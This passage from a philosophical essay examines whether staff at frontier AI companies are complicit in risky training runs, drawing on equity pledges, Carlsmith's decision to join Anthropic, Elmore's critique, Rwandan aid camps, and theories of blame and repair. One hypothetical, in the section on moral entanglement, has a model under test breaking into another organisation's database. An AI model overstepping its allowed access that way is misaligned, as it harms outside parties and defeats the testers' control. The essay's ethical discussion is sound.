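One Anthropic staff member reported, in the discussion with Carlsmith, having made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, the most the company would match. They expected to donate most of the rest as well. The founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, but Canelakes reports that the filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

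Donating removes most of the personal benefit, and it may do a lot of good. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Some of the money might reach the farmer in Malawi, and she would have reason to be glad of it. But she would still face a 1% chance of dying because of the training run, and the engineer would still have helped to carry it out.

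A pledge may not remove the bias either. Suppose a longer-serving employee pledges $1 million in shares and the company adds another $3 million in shares. If the price rises by 10%, her charities gain $400,000, whereas she would have gained $100,000 by keeping her shares. An unselfish person might therefore care more about the share price after the pledge than before. She may also be less suspicious of her own motives, because wanting money for malaria nets doesn't feel greedy.

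Refusing the shares from the start works better against bias, because it leaves an employee with no stake in the share price, no part-ownership of the company and no financial reason to wait for the next vesting date. But if she gets nothing in their place, she does the same work for less pay, and the other shareholders benefit by owning slightly more of the company. If she had accepted the shares and donated them, the money would have gone to charity, and the company would have had to add to it.

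The best choice depends on the employee's job. An evaluator has good reason to refuse shares, or to ask for cash instead, because people rely on her judgement. An infrastructure engineer, whose reports nobody uses to decide whether a model is safe, would probably do more good by accepting the shares and giving them away. Neither choice changes what the engineer's work contributes to the training run. If she says she took the job to donate the proceeds, she admits that she contributes to the run and claims that the good she can do with the money justifies her contribution.

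## Justified complicity: joining in order to reduce the risk

An employee who justifies her contribution claims that she acts rightly, without denying that she is complicit. She can base this claim on giving away her pay or on having joined the company to make it less dangerous.

Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is only pro tanto wrong, so it can still be the right choice overall. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who mixed with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. On their view, Schindler could be complicit and still have done the right thing. *Virtuous accomplices in international criminal law* proposes a similar rule for courts, under which an aid worker who knowingly helps wrongdoers could plead necessity.

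### Aid workers in the Rwandan camps

Lepora and Goodin test their view on the Rwandan refugee camps. In July 1994, cholera struck 850,000 refugees at Goma in Zaire and, by their account, killed more than 80,000 people in ten days. Aid organisations had to work through the camps' leaders, who were responsible for the genocide. The UN refugee agency let these leaders draw up the lists for food distribution, which made it easy for them to steal food. The leaders also chose the 300 people the agency hired to improve security, and they used the camps to recruit and train soldiers.

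Organisations had to choose between strengthening the killers by staying and abandoning people in extreme distress by leaving. Lepora and Goodin think that when every option is wrong in some way, people should choose based on the consequences. They conclude that medical and logistical help was justified at the height of the epidemic, but that organisations should refuse to help where their complicity would do more harm than their aid would do good. They don't think aid workers had to refuse just to avoid being complicit.

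Médecins Sans Frontières, for which Lepora later worked, split over the question. Binet (2003), in *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*, recounts that aid organisations unsuccessfully asked the UN Security Council in November 1994 for a police force to separate the refugees from the killers. The French section considered the medical emergency over. It left Zaire that month and Tanzania in December, and explained its reasons publicly. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help and they thought there was more to try. The Belgians worked to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, while the Dutch gathered evidence to press other countries to act. By July 1995 things had not improved, so the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave too, and had done so by the end of the year.

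The same work can therefore be justified in August and unjustified by December. The sections that stayed were also trying to change something specific, and two of them decided to leave when it didn't change. An AI employee will usually find it much harder to tell whether she is succeeding, because nobody can observe a slightly smaller chance of a future catastrophe the way a doctor can see whether her cholera patients recover.

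### The argument for joining

Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer might reason as follows:

1. My work at the company will lower the risk of catastrophe.
2. It will lower the risk more than my work elsewhere would.
3. No moral constraint forbids me to take part in what the company does.
4. Therefore, I may join.

The second premise can be true even though people don't normally have to take whichever job does the most good. Someone who needs a good result to justify contributing to a wrong has to consider whether she could get that result without the wrong. A surgeon may cut you open to remove a tumour, but not if a pill would work just as well. If the safety researcher could lower the risk equally well at a university, it is hard to see what would justify her contributing to the training run.

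### Doing good at a harmful company

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he doesn't think this settles whether he may work there. In a footnote to his statement, he accepts that, to a first approximation, someone who joins an organisation will push it further in the direction it is already going. A new employee of a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm, unless her work pushes it harder the other way.

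Suppose a company raises the total risk from AI by one percentage point, and hiring a particular researcher makes it one ten-thousandth more effective at everything it does. Hiring her then adds 0.0001 percentage points to the risk. If her research removes 0.0003 points, she lowers the risk by 0.0002 points overall, which amounts to 16,000 fewer expected deaths, even though the company is still harmful. With the same job title and good intentions, she would raise the risk overall if her research removed only 0.00005 points.

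So Carlsmith is right that a company's overall effect doesn't decide the question. But nobody can measure either of the two numbers that do decide it, and a person who wants the job can easily persuade herself that the second is bigger.

He was fairly cautious about his own case. His job would be to write better instructions for Claude, which wouldn't help much if most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from models that disobey their instructions. He had some sympathy with this objection but thought the work was worth trying. He was also wary of counting on Anthropic to make large sacrifices for safety, as one popular account of how an employee might do good there does. He claimed only that the job might be the best way for him to help, and that he would learn more by trying it. Trying a job is a sensible way to resolve doubts about it, as long as he would notice if the trial failed.

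### What else she could do

Carlsmith was less sure about the second premise. He thought that if he left, it would most likely be to do better work elsewhere, not because he had decided that working at an AI company was wrong. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, nonprofits that test models, think tanks and universities as alternatives. People who work there have less access to the newest models, but they don't help a company build the next one.

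Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US (Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*), doesn't think the comparison is close. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, April 2025), she told everyone working at a frontier company to quit. She had favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI in 2016, when it was small enough for them to shape. But she thinks ChatGPT's success set off a race that one more employee among a thousand can't influence, and that someone who joins now is probably "just a henchman for a supervillain megaproject". When Carlsmith announced his move that November, she called him a sellout, as she later recalled in *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*.

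Elmore thinks the main harm of safety staff working at AI companies is that it keeps people silent, rather than that the staff make the models more dangerous. People who work at these companies, hope to work there or have friends there stop warning the public, when they could be building support for a halt. She considers a halt more achievable than making advanced AI safe, since countries have already agreed on treaties against the spread of weapons. When a reader asked whether less worried replacements would make things worse, she said that almost nothing would change at the companies. One reader wondered why the companies would then pay such high salaries, and another suggested that the staff might be making the companies richer without making them safer.

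If Elmore is right, whether someone should join depends heavily on what they would otherwise do. Carlsmith has many readers, so his silence would be a real loss, though he arranged to keep writing. A shy engineer who would otherwise maintain a supermarket's databases would not have rallied anyone, so by her reasoning he does little harm by taking a safety job, unless it makes his friends keep quiet too.

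Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. He argued that working at a frontier company can give people the expertise and the platform to warn the public, and that a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less impact if it had come from an unaffiliated group. There is some evidence for both views. In 2024, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support, and the company dissolved their team. That fits Elmore's view that these companies treat safety staff as expendable. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 did speak up, though they said less than she would have liked.

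### How a job changes beliefs

Elmore also thinks that people who join a company to influence it end up under its influence. One of her readers, who took no position on whether people should join, suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of all of them.

An employee who is as persuasive as each of her colleagues will probably still change her views more than they change theirs. Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 20% joins 999 people who put it at 5%, and each month everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the company's average. After a year, her estimate has fallen to about 9%, while theirs is still almost exactly 5%. This example leaves out the possibility that her colleagues have good arguments, and that convincing one executive may matter more than convincing hundreds of engineers.

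The evidence from real companies is mostly testimony. Zarkesh recognised his motivated reasoning only after he had left Anthropic. The employee who doubted that his shares affected him thought his friends and status did. Cotton-Barratt, however, said the claim that corruption is inevitable didn't match his impression of the people involved. It is also hard to tell how a job affects people's beliefs, because companies attract and hire people who already believe in them. The best evidence would come from asking the same people about their beliefs before and after they joined.

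Carlsmith published his views before he started the job, so readers can see whether they change. He wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, which seems reasonable because some of those opinions may be true. But if he becomes less worried, readers won't easily know whether he learned something or just got used to working there.

This weakens the first two premises even for an honest person. She has to keep judging whether her work still helps, and the job may be distorting that judgement, apart from the influence of any shares she owns. But it doesn't follow that nobody should join, because friends and salaries can distort campaigners' judgement too. Someone who runs an organisation that calls for a pause would also find it awkward to change her mind.

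### George and the weapons laboratory

Even if the first two premises are true, taking part might still be wrong. The classic test is Bernard Williams's story of George the chemist, retold in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support them, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching chemical warfare. George says he opposes it, and the older man answers that the work will go on without him and that the next candidate would pursue it with far more zeal.

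If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, thought many people would doubt this answer, and he objected to a theory that makes it look obvious. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he complained that the theory makes George responsible for what other people do, and that nobody can think this way and keep his integrity. Integrity here means living by the commitments that make you who you are. A utilitarian George would have to drop his opposition to weapons whenever other people's plans meant that dropping it would have better consequences.

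Williams gives good reason to think that comparing outcomes leaves something out. George's own part in making the weapons counts against taking the job, even if refusing makes the world slightly worse. So establishing the first two premises doesn't settle the third. A researcher who turns down a safety job because she can't bear to help with the training run isn't necessarily being squeamish.

But Williams doesn't show that George would do wrong by accepting, and the case against the safety researcher is weaker still. If her deepest commitment is to preventing a catastrophe, she might betray it by staying away. George would do good only by being worse at the job than his rival, while the safety researcher would be working openly towards something she believes in. An infrastructure engineer who joins just to keep out a careless applicant is much more like George, because whenever she does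 her job well, she advances a project she opposes. Integrity can't be the whole test, because a weapons enthusiast could take George's job without betraying any of his commitments, and that wouldn't make the work right.

The better constraint seems to be what the people at risk could accept. Goodin (2013), in *Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's "On Complicity & Compromise"*, asks why a doctor shouldn't treat a torture victim who wants treatment, even though the torturers will start again sooner once his wounds have healed. He asks who the doctor works for, if not her patient. The farmer in Malawi could take a similar view of the safety researcher, who helps with the run that endangers the farmer but leaves her safer than she would otherwise be. The farmer has no such reason to accept an engineer who joins to give his salary to a hospital in Peru, because he adds to her danger for the sake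 of other people.

The third premise is therefore much easier to defend when an employee lowers the same risk that she helps to impose, and for the same people. It was harder to defend in the Rwandan camps, because the refugees wanted the aid but the people in Rwanda whom the camps' leaders planned to attack had good reason to object to it.

Carlsmith's footnote raises another possible constraint. On some theories of rational choice, you should take into account that people who reason as you do will probably choose as you do. Suppose each of 100 worried researchers would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points by joining an AI company, but if all of them join, nobody independent is left to check the companies, which raises the risk by 0.2 points. Each researcher lowers the risk if we take the others' choices as given, but together they raise it by 0.1 points.

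Elsewhere in his statement, Carlsmith argues that Anthropic needn't stop in the hope that its rivals will reason the same way and stop too, because some of them plan to continue regardless. Researchers worried about AI risk can't use this argument as easily, because they do tend to reason alike. He takes seriously the concern that Anthropic already employs too many of them, but he decided to join anyway.

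He doesn't try to work out in detail whether joining passes these tests. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, such as Hubinger, are right to do safety work at these companies. This is weak support, because most of us would have the same intuition about people we know and admire even if they were making a mistake.

### Making the justification credible

Goodin describes complicity as one small compromise after another, each of which a person excuses as the only way to achieve something worthwhile. An employee's reasons for joining could be good in her first year and bad by her third without her noticing. She can guard against this, and give other people some reason to believe her, by deciding in advance what would make her leave, letting outsiders check her reasoning and recording what she has changed.

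The reader who asked who influences whom also suggested publicly committing to yellow lines, where a person would seriously reconsider staying, and red lines, where she would quit. The fictional safety researcher might say that she will reconsider if the executives overrule her team on a release, and quit if the estimate for the next model is still 2%. She shouldn't rely only on the company's safety policy, because the company can rewrite it.

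Carlsmith has done some of this. He named losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to leave, and he hopes that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he would admit it and go. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, but he doesn't specify in his statement what would show that it had to.

Holden Karnofsky, who also joined Anthropic, came closer to stating a red line in an interview, speaking only for himself. He said that if he were running a company whose AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be involved. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, and he didn't think he could set a threshold in advance. That may be good judgement, but an employee is most likely to see unclear signs, so she could seldom use his red line to decide when to leave.

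Outside checks are easier to arrange. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company and to be financially ready to quit. Carlsmith said he would manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and would stay in touch with people who see AI differently. He also published his reasoning and answered some of his critics. But outsiders can check his reasons for joining much better than his work there, since he needs Anthropic's approval to write about it. Without sharing anything confidential, an employee could ask two or three people with no stake in the company to question her once a year about whether she should stay.

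The record of changes won is the hardest condition to meet. A useful record would list what the employee proposed, what the company had planned and what it did in the end, including when it rejected her proposals. Saunders recounts that OpenAI committed not to release its riskier systems after he and his colleagues had argued for it. That would be a good entry, although OpenAI might have made the commitment anyway. Confidentiality may prevent her from publishing the record, but she can still keep it privately.

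No employee seems to have publicly met all of these conditions. The people who joined may still have been right to do so, because a justification can be sound even if nobody else can check it, but the public has to take their word for it. An employee may also have little more than her own good intentions to go on, and Lepora and Goodin don't think good intentions protect people from blame for what they bring about. If the safety researcher looks back after two years and can't find a decision that she changed, she is in much the same position as the Belgian and Dutch sections in July 1995.

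## Blame, leaving and repair

The Belgian and Dutch sections left the camps. An AI employee who decides that her complicity was unjustified can also leave, but she may owe people more than that.

### Who may ask what of her

In *The Deep Structure of Individual Accountability*, Kutz (2000) argues that the right response to a wrongdoer depends on the relations between the people involved and on the position of the person responding. He rejects the common assumption that a wrongdoer deserves a particular response because of what she did and why, whoever is responding.

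In one example, Kutz carelessly breaks a neighbour's vase while dancing on his grand piano at a party. The neighbour is entitled to resent this and ask for an apology, but not to smash Kutz's glasses in return. The other guests may be indignant about their spoiled evening, but they can't justifiably feel personally wronged as the owner does. The right response depends on a person's relation to the harm, but that doesn't make accountability a matter of opinion. Similarly, people standing in different places hear a moving train's whistle at different pitches, and each can be right or wrong about the pitch.

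Kutz distinguishes agents, victims and onlookers, and holds that only victims can forgive a wrong or demand compensation for it. He also thinks people can be accountable for careless conduct that happens to cause no harm. So the farmer in Malawi needn't wait for a catastrophe to resent the infrastructure engineer and ask her to stop.

A global risk threatens almost everyone, so there are hardly any mere onlookers. A journalist who writes about a training run that poses such a risk is exposed to it too, so he can complain on his own behalf. But he can forgive only the wrong done to him. Likewise, if an engineer's mother forgives her for working on the run, a farmer who was also put at risk still has a complaint against her.

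Colleagues are exposed too, but they also take part. If another infrastructure engineer scolds her for doing the same work he does, she can fairly tell him to look at his own job. He would do better to talk about what "we" are doing and ask her to go with him to the managers. If she had hidden a fault from an evaluator, the evaluator could complain more sharply, having relied on her to report it.

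A finding of complicity doesn't permit strangers to threaten the engineer or harass her family. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), a later chapter of the same book, Kutz says that intentional participation meets only a "threshold condition". Participating makes a person accountable in some form, but the form depends on the case.

### Owing something without deserving punishment

Levine thinks nobody should accuse the Dresden crews of homicide, because none of them individually caused the deaths. Petersson would dispute that reason. But Levine also thinks the crews had a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacked. They owed regret, remembrance, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. It seems right that they could owe all this even if no court should have punished them.

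Kelly (2010) explains in *Reparative Justice* why a duty to repair requires less fault than punishment does. When people do wrong together, somebody has to bear the resulting burdens. A participant should bear some of them if her conduct was faulty enough that this would be morally better than leaving them with the victims or spreading them among people who did nothing wrong. She can have this duty without deserving to suffer. Repair might mean telling the truth, repudiating the wrong, helping the victims or reforming an institution.

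Kelly starts by doubting whether wrongdoers could have done better, because some people may be unable to grasp moral reasons or be moved by them. These doubts do little to excuse the infrastructure engineer, who can understand why people object to being endangered. But Kelly's comparison doesn't depend on them. If someone has to spend months finding the flaws in a dangerous system, it is fairer to ask an engineer who built it than to put that burden on the farmer. The comparison doesn't settle how to divide the work between the engineer and the executives, who chose to go ahead and have the means to do more.

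Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that people who build computing systems can have such duties even when they aren't to blame at all. When an autonomous system causes harm, it may be unclear whether anyone controlled it or should have foreseen the harm, because large teams built it and nobody could fully predict what it would do. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

Goetze compares the builders with parents whose child angrily pours gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner. The parents didn't pour it, but we expect them to apologise and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

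He calls the connection moral entanglement, which arises when we can't tell exactly where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Developers choose a model's training data and decide when training is finished, so its behaviour partly reflects their choices even when it surprises them. If a military drone wrongly kills a child, its developers may owe the family an apology, an explanation and perhaps compensation. They might also fix the system, or give up their military contracts and campaign against such weapons.

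This account is most useful for employees with a good excuse. A tester at Anthropic who reasonably believed that a test had no internet access might deserve no blame when the model broke into another organisation's database. But she would be wrong to treat the break-in as no concern of hers, and she could help that organisation understand what happened. The infrastructure engineer has a weaker excuse. She can't predict exactly what the model will do, but she has read the 2% estimate, so she can deserve blame and also owe repair.

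Goetze's measure of how much people owe is less convincing. He thinks entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity, which is why parents usually owe more for their children's conduct than citizens owe for their country's. An engineer who sees herself mainly as a violinist would then owe less than a colleague who did the same work but identified with the company's mission. It seems fairer to base what they owe on what each contributed and what each can still put right. Goetze partly allows for this, since he also thinks computing professionals have special duties because they are best placed to foresee and correct harm.

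### What resigning stops

An engineer who resigns takes no part in future training runs, which matters a great deal if the company is planning many more. But the company still has the model and her code, and the colleagues she trained can now do her job, so her past work may still contribute to harm after she leaves.

If the company replaces a third of its old code each year, about 67% of the engineer's code will still be in use a year after she leaves, and about 30% after three years. A method she taught her colleagues could last longer than any of the code. Her old work may therefore contribute to runs that begin long after her departure, but she doesn't commit a new wrong each day the company uses it.

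Suppose three infrastructure engineers who did the same work for the same reasons resign on the same day. One opens a bakery. Another spends her last weeks documenting every weakness she knows of in the systems she built, asks the executives to withdraw the model, and later helps outside testers examine it. The third joins a rival for higher pay.

All three are equally to blame for what they did before they resigned. The baker has stopped contributing, but she may still owe some repair if she knows something that could make people safer. Her colleague has started that repair but probably can't undo much of her own contribution. She can't make people forget what she taught them, and secretly deleting her code would be sabotage that might disable a safeguard. Even if the executives ignore her, she has repudiated the run in a way that the baker hasn't.

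The engineer who joined the rival has stopped contributing to one project and started contributing to another. If the rival is imposing a similar risk without justification, she becomes complicit in that too. Her knowledge may also help it catch up, which would give the executives at her old company another reason to hurry. If she moved because the rival was much safer, she might have a good defence for joining it, but she would still have contributed to the earlier run.

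Leaving immediately isn't always the best first step. If only one engineer understands the alarm that halts a dangerous run, she may make everyone less safe by leaving at once. She should probably teach someone else how the alarm works first, even though this also helps the company carry on.

An employee can also become complicit after she leaves. A reviewer of Mellema's book distinguishes contributing to a wrong from helping the wrongdoer get away with it, which the common law calls complicity after the fact. A former employee would be complicit in this second way if she falsely told investigators that the executives had never seen the 2% estimate.

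Kelly thinks people can take responsibility better if they can still understand the reasons they once acted on, though an employee who has changed her mind may want to describe her former self as a different person. The infrastructure engineer can admit that interesting problems and good pay once seemed reason enough to keep the chips running, and explain why she now thinks they weren't.

### Repairing a risk

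Nobody can give back a risk the way a thief can return a stolen bicycle. What people can repair depends partly on whether the danger still exists. If the company is running the model, or could start it again, they can still make it less dangerous. If the company has erased every copy and nothing went wrong, no danger is left. If, as Bowen holds, risk is not itself a harm, the people exposed may then have lost nothing that money could replace. The engineer could still owe them an admission that she risked their lives.

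While the danger lasts, reducing it is the best form of repair. Suppose an engineer's work added 0.0002 percentage points to the risk, and she then lowers the remaining risk by the same amount by testing models for an independent institute. People end up about as safe as if she had done neither. In practice she can't measure either number, so she will never know when she has done enough. Her later work also doesn't change the fact that she took the gamble. If a driver races through a village and later pays for a pedestrian crossing, the villagers may be glad of the crossing but still resent him for having put them in danger.

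An employee can't pay enough compensation to matter, though a company or a government might be able to. If an engineer divided $10 million equally among eight billion people, each would get about an eighth of a cent. If she gave it all to a few poor families, almost everyone she endangered would get nothing. Paying for independent safety tests would be closer to repair, because it could protect everyone who bore the risk.

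Disclosure is often the most useful thing one employee can do, because people can't object to a danger or protect themselves from it if they don't know about it. All 3,000 people at the fictional company can read the 2% estimate, but the farmer and most legislators can't. The engineer may also know that managers continued a run after an alarm, or that a safeguard has never worked properly.

An employee who goes public shouldn't publish instructions for getting round a safeguard, because they would help attackers. She should give them only to people who can fix it. She may also have promised to keep the company's secrets, as Sharma had at Anthropic. Such promises matter, but the people at risk never agreed to them. Her promise shouldn't bind her if the company is concealing a grave danger and she has no quieter way of getting someone to deal with it. She could still face a lawsuit, so an employee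 with little money and a family to support has a better excuse for silence than a millionaire.

### Is the charge unfair?

If the training run is wrong, much of the fictional company's staff may be complicit in it. That charge can seem unfair, because most of them are no worse than other people.

In an online exchange in 2025, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable objected to a suggestion that staff at AI companies are evil. The employee thought most of them ranged from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people trying their best. The employee also saw about a 25% chance that their own work was a terrible mistake. A critic replied that not knowing the consequences doesn't always clear people of responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a swindle should help the customers it robbed. The employee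 accepted that negligence or wilful ignorance was a reasonable charge, and possibly the main moral failing of many people at these companies.

Another participant pointed out that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion, and couldn't see why working on AI should show better character than working for a tobacco company. The employee answered that it makes no sense to judge people by a calculation based on beliefs they don't share. This is a good answer about character, because someone who sincerely thinks a product is safe isn't willing to kill anyone with it. But the more people the product could kill, the more carefully she should check whether it is safe.

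Any single label of blame for the whole staff would be unfair to some of them. "Negligent" fits the fictional product engineer, who suspects the estimate is too high but has made little effort to find out. The infrastructure engineer has read the estimate and carried on, so if the run is unjustified, she is reckless, which is worse. Neither word fits the safety researcher if she has good grounds for thinking she lowers the danger.

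Blame comes in degrees, which answers part of the objection. The recruit who fixed one bug may deserve very little, and her only duty might be to look honestly at the estimate and her reasons for staying.

Most people hear "complicit" as an accusation, however carefully a philosopher qualifies it. Employees who feel accused may stop listening, or the most conscientious may leave and be replaced by people who care less. But criticism from friends may finally make an employee examine her work. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is speaking and what they ask her to do.

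*Relating Responsibly* reports the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's view that when it isn't yet common knowledge that something is wrong, it is acceptable to reproach people for doing it, whether or not they are individually to blame. This could justify speaking sharply to an employee who has never seen a problem with her job. But informed people still disagree about whether the AI companies are doing wrong, so a critic should be ready to argue that point first.

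In *Beyond Complicity*, Banner suggests turning attention from blame to lasting changes in the system. A law requiring independent tests before every large training run would probably protect the farmer better than the guilt of 3,000 people would. But legislators would need to learn how such tests fail and how companies get around them, and many of the people who could explain this have worked on training runs.
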